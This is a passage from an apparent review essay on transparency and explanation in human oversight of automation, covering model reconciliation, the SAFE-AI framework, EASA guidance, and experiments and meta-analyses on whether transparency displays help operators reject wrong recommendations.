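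Researchers can also ask participants to think aloud while they work, draw a diagram of how the system operates, choose the closest of several diagrams, teach the system to someone else, or find a mistake planted in a description of it. These methods can reveal what a person believes, whereas a failed prediction shows only that the person has misunderstood something. But researchers have to compare the answers with a correct account of how the system works, and nobody may have one for a large neural network. People also vary in how well they can explain what they know. A prediction test avoids both problems because researchers only have to compare the predictions with the system's actual behavior.

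None of these is quite a test of situation awareness. An experimenter would measure that by asking what the aircraft is doing now and what will happen as a result, whereas questions about situations the person has not yet faced measure a mental model.

### Model reconciliation

If explanations are meant to correct people's mental models, a system has to identify which part of the model to correct. Early expert systems skipped this step and presented their chain of reasoning. Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues called such explanations "soliloquies," a term the National Academies committee repeats. These explanations at best give people more information than they want, and at worst rest on a model that the listener does not share.

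Chakraborti, Subbarao Kambhampati and others proposed "model reconciliation" instead. They work in AI planning, the field that builds programs to choose sequences of actions. The system has a model of the task, which includes the starting situation, the goal, the available actions and their costs, and it chooses the best plan according to that model. The person has a different model, in which another plan looks better or the system's plan looks impossible. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the system's plan the best one in that model too, and the system looks for the smallest such set.

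For example, suppose the aircraft can reach the search area through a valley or along the coast. The supervisor thinks the valley takes 50 minutes and the coast 60, and so expects the valley. The aircraft takes the coast. Its model differs from the supervisor's in three ways:

- A headwind adds 15 minutes to the valley route.
- A tailwind saves 5 minutes on the coast route.
- The camera has a new lens.

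The program applies possible corrections to the supervisor's model, starting with one at a time, and checks which route then looks faster.

| Correction to the supervisor's model | Valley | Coast | Route the supervisor would now choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 min | 60 min | Valley |
| New lens | 50 min | 60 min | Valley |
| Tailwind on the coast | 50 min | 55 min | Valley |
| Headwind in the valley | 65 min | 60 min | Coast |

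The smallest sufficient explanation is therefore "There is a headwind in the valley that adds 15 minutes." The aircraft can leave out the tailwind and the lens, even though the tailwind was part of its calculation. Finding such an explanation is easy with three differences, which can form only seven sets of corrections. With 20 differences there are more than a million sets, so the program needs an efficient way to search.

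The smallest correction is easy for a busy person to absorb, but it can leave the mental model partly wrong. The supervisor in the example still thinks the coast takes 60 minutes when it takes 55. If the valley headwind weakens the next day and adds only 8 minutes, the valley will take 58 minutes and the supervisor will expect the aircraft to choose it. The aircraft will take the coast again because that route is still 3 minutes faster. The first day's explanation was true and justified that day's choice, but it did not prepare the supervisor for the next one. A debriefing would be a good time to mention the tailwind as well.

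The method also assumes that the system has an accurate model of the person's beliefs. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's group largely avoided this problem by writing the "human" model in a form the program could read. A real supervisor's beliefs are harder to determine, and measuring them in the ways described above before every explanation would take far too long. Yet mismatches do arise in practice. Patterson, Seppelt and colleagues describe "critical conflicts" between what operators expected and what the software planned in evaluations of US Navy mission-planning software for unmanned vehicles.

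In those cases, the operators could at least see that something was wrong. Kambhampati thinks people ask for an explanation when they notice that their model differs from someone else's, so they may not ask when they wrongly assume the models match. A system with a good estimate of the overseer's model could then correct the overseer without being asked.

### When events depart from the plan

The main weakness of displaced transparency is that a plan can leave the supervisor confidently wrong. Suppose the aircraft's radio fails and it turns back at minute 30. At minute 45, the supervisor can still answer every question in the mission table from the plan, but every answer is false. A supervisor who had never seen the plan would at least know that they didn't have the answers.

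Reporting only deviations makes this harder to notice, because silence has several possible causes. The mission may be going well, the radio may be dead, or the aircraft may have strayed from the plan without detecting it, perhaps because its navigation is faulty. A brief, regular confirmation would expose a dead radio, and Miller accepts that confirmations can be useful even when they seem redundant. But an aircraft that wrongly calculates that it is on course will still send the confirmation. A display fed by the same navigation data would show the same error, so the supervisor needs an independent source, such as radar, to catch it.

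Miller concedes that plans go wrong and that a supervisor without communication will not find out, but argues that a shared plan still helps people recover. If a fuel leak makes it impossible to keep monitoring, the supervisor already knows roughly where the aircraft is, that it has found a target, and how much range it needs to get home. The supervisor then needs only one message about the leak to understand that the monitoring has to stop. Miller also expects people who have thought through what could go wrong to be better at predicting a teammate's behavior in situations that no plan covered. He had not tested this with people and machines when he proposed it, and later experiments on the timing of information are only partly relevant. He also acknowledges that planning and debriefing can produce groupthink, in which everyone shares the same wrong model.

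*Building team effectiveness through adaptation* argues that when a human team's task changes, its shared mental model may no longer fit, and the team then has to change how much it relies on implicit coordination. In the same situation, Miller's supervisor would probably have to go back to asking questions and reading detailed reports. This is likely to happen in an emergency, when the supervisor has the least attention to spare, so displaced transparency reduces the need for live information but does not remove it in emergencies. If the link is also down, the supervisor can rely only on what the plan already allows for, such as an instruction to fly home after a set time without contact.

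## The view that explanation and transparency are one problem

Endsley and Miller disagree about when overseers should receive information, but other researchers doubt that timing separates transparency from explanation. In their view, the usual distinction combines three choices that a designer can make separately: what the information is about, when the overseer gets it and what it is for. Display transparency mainly gives the system's state and forecast during the work so that the overseer can act, while explainability gives reasons afterward so that the overseer can learn. Many other combinations are possible.

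Some of them already exist. Miller's supervisor learns the aircraft's plan, reasons and next steps before takeoff. The second level of the SAT model puts reasons on a live screen. For example, one operator read that the drone Hawk was the fastest. In a 2016 experiment described by the National Academies committee, Mercado and colleagues found that adding such reasons to a display raised operators' correct use of the agent by 11% and their correct rejections by 12%. Conversely, flight recorders preserve an aircraft's states for investigators to review later.

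The National Academies committee does not always tie explanation to the past. It describes explainability as backward-looking in its main text, but its glossary defines the term as support for understanding the "logic, process, factors, or reasoning" behind a system's actions or recommendations, without mentioning time.

### SAFE-AI: explanation at three levels

The fullest attempt to treat explanation and transparency as one problem is Sanneman and Shah's *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). They adopt David Gunning and David Aha's broad definition of explainable AI, under which a system should explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave. They then sort explanations by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

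Level 1, explanation for perception, covers what the system did or is doing, including its inputs and outputs. For a program that labels a picture, this may be only the label. Providing this explanation becomes difficult when a system has many inputs and outputs but only a few matter to the person, because the designer has to work out which ones.

Level 2, explanation for comprehension, covers why the system took a particular action and what that means for its goals. Such an explanation might identify the part of an image that most influenced a label, or the constraint that ruled out a robot's shorter route. People who ask why often have an alternative in mind, so Sanneman and Shah advise designers to work out the most likely alternative. The driver of the braking car, for example, presumably wants to know why it did not stay at 70 mph.

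Level 3, explanation for projection, covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances and what would have to change for it to act differently. For example, a driver might ask whether the car would still brake if the shadow were fainter, or how faint the shadow would have to be for the car not to brake. A level 2 explanation may answer neither question, because a driver can know that a dark patch set off the braking without knowing how dark a patch has to be to do so.

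The scheme is close to the SAT model, but Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from level 1 to level 2, since a goal helps explain an action. They also add the what-if questions to level 3 and start from the person instead of the agent. Designers do a separate goal analysis for each person, of the kind Endsley recommends for displays. In the paper's example, an engineer and a scientist watch a rover search another planet for water. They need different explanations from it because the engineer is responsible for its health and the scientist for its research.

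Sanneman and Shah treat timing separately, as a matter of workload. The levels determine what information a person needs, and the person's other tasks determine when and how to give it. Designers have to limit both the size of each message and the number of messages over a period. If the system waits until the person is less busy to give a reason, that reason is still a level 2 explanation.

### Testing explanations with situation awareness questions

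If explanations are supposed to produce situation awareness, researchers can test them with the methods they already use for displays. Sanneman and Shah propose the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. It resembles the prediction tests for mental models, but the experimenter freezes the simulation at random moments and asks about the situation at that point. While the rover drives between two sites, the engineer might have to answer these questions:

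- What is the rover's current battery level? (level 1)
- How much power does it need to reach the next location? (level 2)
- Does it have enough to get there and perform the science task? (level 3)

Suppose the battery is at 60%, the drive will use 35 percentage points and the science task another 30. An engineer who knows only the first two figures can work out that the rover will arrive with 25%, but not that the battery will run out before the task is finished. The test would show that the interface supported the first two levels but not the third.

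Researchers can apply the test to both displays and explanations. Chen and colleagues have used similar questions to compare SAT interfaces, and Sanneman and Shah report that comprehension and prediction improved as the interfaces showed more information.

None of the rover questions is about why the rover did something, although reasons are the main content of level 2. A freeze also doesn't suit all of level 3. "Will the car speed up again after the shadow?" tests situation awareness, but "Would it have braked for a fainter shadow?" tests the mental model, and a researcher who combined the two scores could not tell which one an explanation had improved. Sanneman and Shah proposed the test but reported no experiment with it.

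### Disclosing and clarifying

SAFE-AI uses the word "explanation" very broadly. If a system's outputs count as explanations, so does the reading on a speedometer. Verhagen avoids this by distinguishing disclosing from clarifying. A transparent system discloses its goals, knowledge, decisions and actions, which answers "what" questions. An explainable system also clarifies them by adding causes and connections, which answers "how" and "why" questions.

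In one of his examples, an AI agent helping to rescue people after an earthquake discloses that its goal is to save injured children first. A human teammate might wrongly conclude that the area contains many children and few adults. The agent can prevent this mistake by adding, in the same message, that it puts children first because they are the most vulnerable.

Verhagen calls a system "interpretable" if it only discloses information, because people can give the information meaning but have to make the connections themselves. A system that also clarifies the information is "understandable," which demands less mental effort. He therefore counts SAFE-AI's first level as transparency and its second as explainability. The third can be either. For example, a car that announces it will slow down in half a mile is transparent, and if it adds that a bridge casts a shadow there, it is also explaining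 why.

If Verhagen is right about effort, a short reason could make a live display easier to use, whereas Endsley worries about how long reasons take to absorb. But the difference in effort comes from Verhagen's definitions, not from an experiment. His dissertation does include a robot, designed with the Rotterdam fire brigade, that gives firefighters its reasons during the work. It proposes the next point to drive to in a building, explains the choice and drives there by itself.

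### How Europe's aviation regulator treats timing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked out the timing of explanations in more detail than most. It released the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 (AIN, 2024). The paper is early, non-binding guidance for companies that will want approval for AI systems.

EASA divides explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed information about how a model works. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need "operational explainability," understandable information on how the system reached its results. EASA's general definition of explainability requires "appropriate timing," so timing is a part of explainability that the designer chooses.

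Explanation begins in training. EASA calls what users learn there "latent explainability," because they can later use it to work out for themselves why the system is acting as it is. During operation, the system should inform users before it does anything that affects the conduct of the flight. If it can lower the landing gear, for instance, the crew should know beforehand, because the aircraft will perform differently. The system can inform users about decisions with long-term effects while carrying them out. Afterward, it may explain itself on request or to update the user's situation awareness. Developers also have to provide a way to record inputs and outputs in sequence, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

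One of EASA's objectives for operational explainability is that users learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. Endsley would call this display transparency, but EASA treats it as another thing to explain at the right moment.

EASA is less clear about emergencies. In one passage, it wants concise explanations in time-critical situations so that users can follow what the system is doing. In another, it sees "no need or benefit" in giving users an explanation in real time. The passages are compatible if the second means a full explanation, but EASA does not say so. EASA is still developing its guidance. In 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the paper, open for comment until August 12, 2026, which would extend it to more autonomous systems whose users may be remote or absent.

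### Content and time in the braking car

The table separates content from time, using the example of the car that brakes on an empty road. The entries are invented and assume that a shadow caused the braking.

| | Before the drive | While the car brakes | That evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The car senses the road with cameras only | Braking, with an outline around the detected object | A replay of the camera view and the car's speed |
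| Reasons | Hard shadows can look like obstacles to the cameras | A label on the outline reading "dark shape in lane" | The part of the image that set off the braking |
| Forecast | The car may brake under the bridges on today's route | Slowing to 55 mph, with more shadows in the next mile | The kinds of road where it may happen again |

The National Academies committee's two definitions cover four of the nine cells. Display transparency covers the middle column, including the reasons, because the committee listed reasons among the things a display should show. Explainability covers the reasons given that evening. It arguably also covers the label in the middle, since the committee accepted that a system can explain a decision while presenting it.

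That leaves out the whole first column, as well as the evening replay and the evening forecast. The committee discussed training and briefings, but neither definition includes them. A generous reading of "factors" might include the replay. The committee also expected explanations to help people predict the system later, though it did not define a forecast as an explanation. Most of what Miller recommends falls in these five cells, which partly explains why his proposal doesn't fit either term well.

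The table leaves out purpose because the same information can serve more than one. The label "dark shape in lane" helps the driver decide whether to press the accelerator. After seeing the label appear over ten shadows, the driver has also learned where the car tends to make mistakes, so the live display has improved the driver's mental model. Conversely, EASA expects what pilots learn in training to support their situation awareness in flight.

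### Where the two come apart

Endsley and the committee could accept everything in this table and still treat displays and explanations as separate tasks. They base this separation on time pressure, and the committee made an exception for decisions that leave time to review an explanation. Sanneman and Shah reach much the same practical conclusion based on workload, because they expect people to miss all or part of an explanation that arrives when other tasks need their attention.

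But time pressure limits how long a message can be more than what it can be about. "Dark shape in lane" is a reason, and a driver can read it about as fast as "slowing to 55 mph." This part of the dispute is therefore about message length, and designers can make some reasons brief.

A system's reasons are harder to establish than its state, and shortening the explanation doesn't change that. A car can measure its own speed, but engineers usually have to estimate why a neural network registered an obstacle. LIME, one method that Sanneman and Shah describe, builds a simpler approximation of the network's behavior and finds which features of the input mattered most in that approximation, which may be wrong. Sanneman and Shah warn that a system can classify things well and still explain its classifications badly, and EASA asks developers to ensure that explanations are valid. The driver can compare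 the stated reason with the recorded image in the evening, but there is no time to do so during the braking, when a confident but wrong label could lead the driver to let the car slow down in front of a truck. The reason given for choosing Hawk was safer to display because it relied on the drone's speed, which the designers could check beforehand.

### Which evidence applies to which design

The dispute matters most for how researchers use each other's results. If explanation and transparency are one problem, a finding that explanations lead people to accept wrong advice is also a warning about live displays that give reasons, and the gains that Mercado and colleagues measured would count in favor of explanations. If they are separate, neither conclusion follows. Researchers are strongly tempted to borrow results because few have tested explanations on people. Verhagen cites an estimate that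 fewer than 1% of explainable AI studies do.

It seems safest to apply results from one design to another only when both give similar information, at a similar point in the work and with similar time to use it. In 2022 the committee treated much of this as unknown. It asked for research on which information works best in real time, in advance or in review for different operations and degrees of time pressure, and on whether to show it continuously, in sequence or on demand. If participants in an experiment can study the reasons shown with a recommendation for as long as they like, the result is reasonable evidence about a doctor reading a scan with a program's diagnosis next to it. It is much weaker evidence about the driver, even if the car presents its reasons in the same words.

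## Do real-time displays help people catch an AI's errors?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with one kind of task. A participant plays the operator of several uncrewed vehicles, and for each mission a program recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as the alternative. Plan A is usually, but not always, better. The researchers vary how much the screen shows about the recommendation and measure how often participants accept correct recommendations (the hit rate). They also measure how often participants reject wrong ones (the correct rejection rate), which is the only one of the two rates that shows whether people catch errors.

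### Early gains

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the first experiments to compare screens based on the SAT model. Participants completed eight missions with each of three screens. The first showed only the recommended plan. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The third also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the recommendation wrong. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller screens, and the figures for the plan-only screen are calculated from the gains.

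| What the screen showed | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing reasons raised the rates at which participants accepted good plans and rejected bad ones by about the same amount. The statement of uncertainty hardly changed how many good plans they accepted, but it led them to reject many more bad ones. Accepting every plan would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Participants did only slightly better with the plan alone, at about 68%, but reached about 86% with the fullest screen. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

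These gains are impressive but are based on few errors. Each participant saw only three bad plans per screen, so the 14-point gain from stating the uncertainty amounts to less than one extra bad plan caught for every two participants.

Other early experiments had less clear results. Stowers and colleagues, who wrote the screen messages about the drone Hawk, found the highest hit rate when operators saw everything, including the uncertainty, but their 2016 paper did not report full statistics. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with help from a program that suggested route changes. When the program gave a reason, such as dense fog, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also gave the time of the fog report, most of that benefit disappeared. Bhaskara's explanation is that too much information can make operators complacent.

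### A test with 200 missions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave people many more errors to catch. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, half with a low-transparency screen and half with a high-transparency one. They had up to 25 seconds per mission to accept or reject advice from a program called the Recommender, and then learned whether they and the program had been right. The Recommender was a simulation that was right in 75% of missions, and the researchers chose beforehand which ones it would get wrong.

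In each mission, participants chose between two vehicles based on how soon each would reach the search area, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The screen showed how much each measure counted, for example 80% for one and 10% for each of the others. Symbols on a map marked conditions such as rain. A condition on a vehicle's path changed one of that vehicle's scores by a stated amount, and participants could ignore conditions elsewhere. Both screens showed all this information, so participants could always work out the answer themselves.

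The low-transparency screen added a table whose row heights showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each measure. On the high-transparency screen, the table also labeled each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each measure, and three bar graphs showed the scores the Recommender had calculated. Symbols above each bar showed which conditions the Recommender had counted, along with the amount each had added or subtracted. A green border marked the better vehicle.

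When the Recommender was wrong, it had missed a condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. Suppose speed counts for 80%, the aircraft needs 30 minutes and the boat 35, and a thunderstorm on the aircraft's path adds 14 minutes. The boat is then faster, because the aircraft needs 44 minutes. If the Recommender misses the storm, the high-transparency screen shows the aircraft at 30 minutes with a green border and the label "better." The only clue in the graph is the missing storm symbol, and participants have to compare the graph with the map to notice it. With the low-transparency screen, they have to look at the map anyway, because nothing else gives them the adjusted times.

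This may be why the results for right and wrong advice were so different. Among the 64 participants who were told nothing about the Recommender's confidence, the hit rate rose from .85 with the low-transparency screen to .91 with the high-transparency one, while the correct rejection rate rose only from .72 to .73. Over 100 missions, these rates would produce the following results:

| Outcome per 100 missions | Low transparency | High transparency |
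|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 75 | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 25 | 7 | 7 |

Before rounding, participants made the right choice in 81.75 missions with the low-transparency screen and 86.5 with the high-transparency screen. Accepting more good advice accounted for 4.5 of the 4.75 additional missions, and rejecting more bad advice accounted for only 0.25. An organization would be right to choose the high-transparency screen if it wanted more missions to go well, but it couldn't count on that screen to stop bad plans.

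In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the same participants had chosen correctly 84% of the time, so they did no better with its advice and the low-transparency screen than they had alone. This comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice. They trusted the Recommender more when they used the fuller screen, although it was wrong just as often.

### Sensitivity and response bias

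Signal detection theory separates two things that could make someone accept more good advice. One is sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The other is response bias, written c, which measures how readily the person agrees regardless of whether the advice is right. The formulas use H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong advice that the person accepts:

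d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so .50 becomes 0 and .84 becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the person leans toward agreeing.

With the low-transparency screen, H was .85 and F was .28. These convert to z-scores of 1.04 and −0.58, giving a d′ of 1.62 and a c of −0.23. With the high-transparency screen, H was .91 and F was .27, giving a d′ of 1.95 and a c of −0.36. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated both measures for each person before averaging, so their figures differ slightly. They found that d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and c fell from −0.23 to −0.40.

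Participants therefore became better at telling good advice from bad, but also more willing to agree. Both changes made them more likely to accept right advice, but their effects on wrong advice almost canceled out. If participants had improved at telling the two apart without becoming more willing to agree, they would have rejected about 77% of the wrong advice instead of 73%. They would have caught one more bad plan per 100 missions, but turned down about two more good ones.

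When advice is right three times out of four and both kinds of error are equally serious, it makes sense to lean toward agreeing with the program. By the standard formula, participants with the fuller screen would have scored best with a c of about −0.56, so they leaned less than they should have. But the two errors are rarely equally serious for overseers, since accepting a bad plan may lose the vehicle while rejecting a good one may waste some fuel.

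*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the automated advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty. When the risk was high, they checked more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. Higher transparency made them check less without making their decisions more accurate. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, since participants saved effort and accuracy did not suffer. It is less reassuring in jobs where the person is there mainly to check the AI.

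### When the advice is usually right

People may also check less when they expect the advice to be right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. Both displays showed the calculated scores, but only the more detailed one showed how the Recommender had arrived at them. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the information behind each recommendation was accurate. Accepting a good plan counted as a hit only if they also judged the information correctly, which made it harder to score a hit by agreeing without thinking.

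Even so, the hit rate rose from .88 to .94 with the fuller screen, mainly when the Recommender was less reliable. With the simpler screen, participants scored fewer hits when the Recommender was often wrong, but with the fuller screen that difference nearly disappeared. Transparency therefore helped people use good advice from a program with a poor record.

When the Recommender was 90% reliable, the fuller screen did not help participants reject wrong plans. They rejected 65% with it and 67% with the simpler screen. With the fuller screen and a 65% reliable Recommender, they rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants stopped scrutinizing the display once they had learned that the advice was usually right, but the researchers could not tell whether people had stopped looking or had looked without understanding. The 11-point difference between the two reliability levels is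 also uncertain, because it was significant in a planned comparison but a broader test found no significant interaction between screen and reliability. Each person with the 90% reliable Recommender also saw at most 12 missions with faulty information.

Similar signs appear outside vehicle control. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, asked people to decide whether to close a school because of a snow forecast, and showed some of them the raw data behind it. In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, the data tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants followed a decision aid 71% of the time when it was wrong. An explanation raised their trust but did not change how often they followed the aid when it was wrong.

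If this pattern holds, displays help least with very reliable systems. That would be a serious problem for oversight because, according to Endsley's automation conundrum, people are also least prepared to catch these systems' errors.

### Stating the program's confidence

An obvious remedy is to tell people when to check. The other 67 participants in the 2024 experiment also saw a label rating the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Tatasciore and colleagues told them that these meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Each label appeared in 50 of every 100 missions, and 5 of the 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, compared with 20 of the 50 "somewhat confident" ones.

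The labels affected participants' decisions. Participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labeled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of those labeled "highly" confident. They also accepted fewer of the right ones under the "somewhat" label, 87% compared with 91%. Their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity) was about the same under both labels, and only their overall tendency to accept recommendations (bias) changed. Over all missions, the label had no net benefit. With the high-transparency screen, both groups had a hit rate of .91 and a correct rejection rate of .73.

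Tatasciore and colleagues hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt participants to study the fuller screen more closely, making the two aids more useful together than apart. They found no sign of this. Participants seem to have treated the label as a reason to disagree more often rather than as a cue to find out what was wrong.

Even the less confident advice was right 60% of the time, so a participant who rejected all of it would have chosen correctly in only 20 of those 50 missions, compared with 30 by accepting it all. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment on in-flight icing, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually right. Pilots who saw the confidence information were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. But many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which meant they rejected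 good advice too.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing the strength of an aid's advice, whether as a rating, odds or a percentage. Wiczorek and Manzey found that people did better with alarms that had an intermediate "potentially too high" stage than with simple on-off alarms. Participants in the alarm study also had a second task, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a quick cue may help more when people have little time to check. If so, such cues would help a driver or a drone operator more than someone with only one screen to study.

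Confidence labels can weaken oversight when a system does not detect that it has missed something. Its confidence may stay high, and the label then discourages people from making the check that might have revealed the error. Participants accepted more than a third of the wrong recommendations that came with high confidence.

### Removing the recommendation, or reminding people to check

Perhaps people check less because the program has already given them an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied the recommendation separately from the information that usually comes with it. Participants chose vehicles with no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount, and with or without a recommendation. The recommendation made their choices faster and more accurate, but it also made them worse at telling whether the information on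 the screen was accurate. They seemed to scrutinize that information more when they decided without a recommendation.

Additional information improved people's choice of vehicle only when it came with a recommendation. Without one, people examined the display more carefully but did not make better choices. The researchers had expected the information to be more useful without a recommendation.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve how accurately they used the advice, although the high-transparency screen again did. If carelessness had been the problem, the messages would probably have helped somewhat. The errors may have been hard to see even for those who looked.

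### Why did Mercado's participants reject more bad plans?

Compared with showing the plan alone, the fullest screen raised correct rejections by 26 points in Mercado and colleagues' experiment but by one point in the 2024 experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which higher transparency lowered correct rejections and sensitivity. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ, although the tasks look similar.

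The most important difference is probably where the errors came from. The information that Mercado and colleagues displayed about the agent's reasoning was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The reasons for a plan might be true but leave out something in an intelligence message that the operator had read, and accurate reasons make such a gap easier to notice. The Recommender's errors, by contrast, were in the display itself. When it missed a storm, the bar, the green border and the word "better" were all wrong, so the fuller screen gave participants more false information as well as more ways to detect it.

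The two fullest screens also differed in content. Mercado and colleagues told operators what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed. The high-transparency screen in the 2024 experiment showed the calculated effects of the weather as definite numbers, and its confidence label indicated doubt without identifying what was uncertain. An operator who reads that the effect of fog is uncertain knows what to check, but one who reads "somewhat confident" has to check everything. This fits the large rise in correct rejections when Mercado and colleagues added the uncertainty, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the reasons alone had already raised correct rejections by 12 points.

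Mercado and colleagues' participants also had more room to improve. When they saw only the plan, they rejected 55% of bad plans, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in the 2024 experiment already rejected 72% with the low-transparency screen, because the map and the weightings gave them all the information they needed.

The share of wrong advice was also higher in the earlier experiment (37.5%) than in the later one (25%), but this is unlikely to be the main reason their results differed. Although people who expect more errors may look harder for them, Gegoff and colleagues' less reliable Recommender gave faulty information about as often as Mercado's agent was wrong, and they still found no significant effect of transparency on correct rejections.

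When the car brakes for a shadow, the error is in what the system perceives, as in the 2024 experiment, so an outline around the supposed obstacle would be wrong too. But as in Mercado's experiment, the driver has other information to check against, in this case a direct view of the empty road. An outline with nothing in it is also much easier to notice than a missing symbol in a bar graph. The vehicle experiments do not test a mismatch this obvious.

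### What the reviews conclude

Findings also differ between reviews of display transparency, partly because the reviews cover different questions. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical work, in fields including military operations, driving, aviation and nuclear power. Four of these experiments measured how accurately people responded to a system's proposals. In three, transparency improved both the acceptance of right proposals and the rejection of wrong ones. The fourth found no effect.

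These results can be tallied but not averaged, because some papers gave full statistics and others almost none. The tally does not show how large the effects are. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and the search for papers ended in January 2021, before most of the experiments with the Recommender appeared.

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) averaged results from 81 studies using effect sizes, which put results from different experiments on one scale. By convention, an effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Overall, error rates fell when researchers introduced or increased transparency, with a large effect size of 0.99. This result changes when routine work and automation failures are analysed separately.

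| Effect of more transparency | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors when the automation failed, but by less than half as much as in routine work. It also increased people's dependence on the automation most when the automation failed. Tatasciore and colleagues found something similar. However, the averages for dependence and errors may come from different experiments, so they do not show that the same people depended more on the automation and made fewer errors.

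Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, a human factors engineer, reached a more skeptical conclusion in her 2023 doctoral research at the University of Toronto. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a set of slides on that work, describes the 46 eligible experiments she found, 30 of which measured task performance. She did not think it made sense to average them all, because one might add only reasons to a plan while another added reasons, forecasts and uncertainty at once. She therefore grouped experiments by how many types of information they added. One of her analyses covered ten experiments that compared the same screen with and without one type of information.

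In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi calculated an effect size for each of ten experiments, then took a weighted average using a method that allows the true effect to differ between experiments. She found that one cannot conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in experiments comparable to these. Transparency may still have an effect, because an average from ten experiments with differing results is uncertain, and failures in some settings could hide a real benefit in others. She concluded that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle that designers can apply anywhere.

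The two meta-analyses can both be right. Sargent and colleagues included far more experiments, which makes their average more precise but also mixes very different displays. Rajabiyazdi compared similar experiments, which left too few for firm conclusions. Adding a single type of information is also a smaller change than many designers would make, so one would expect a smaller effect. When she made her slides, she had not yet assessed the quality of the experiments or whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, which would make the published average too favorable.

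For a single well-studied task, the effect seems to lie between the two. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which let people choose what information to see, was planned on the assumption that higher transparency has an effect of 0.43 on the accuracy of automation use, based on the same researchers' earlier experiments. That is less than half the average reduction in errors that Sargent and colleagues found. However, none of these averages is for correct rejections alone, and overall performance can improve a good deal without people catching more errors.

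### An experiment that could settle the matter

The most useful next experiment would separately vary the two main differences between Mercado's task and the Recommender's. In half the missions with a wrong recommendation, the display would be accurate and participants would have to notice a conflict with an outside report. In the other half, the display would contain the mistake. Participants would use a basic display, one with reasons, and one with reasons and a statement of what was in doubt. The share of wrong recommendations and the raw data available to participants would stay the same throughout.

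If reasons helped people reject bad plans only when the display was accurate, designers would know that reasons expose gaps in a system's information but not faults in its calculations. If the statement of doubt helped with both kinds of error, it would be worth adding to almost any display. But the researchers would also have to include errors that the system does not detect, where the statement is missing or identifies the wrong problem, because otherwise they would be testing a system that always detects its own weak points.

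Each participant would need to see far more than three bad plans per screen. With 25, one more catch would change a person's correct rejection rate by four points instead of 33. Eye tracking, which Gegoff and colleagues recommend, could show whether people who accepted a bad plan had looked at the part of the display that was wrong. Designers would need to draw attention to the error if people hadn't looked at it, or make it easier to recognize if they had looked and still agreed.

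## Do real-time displays overload the overseer?

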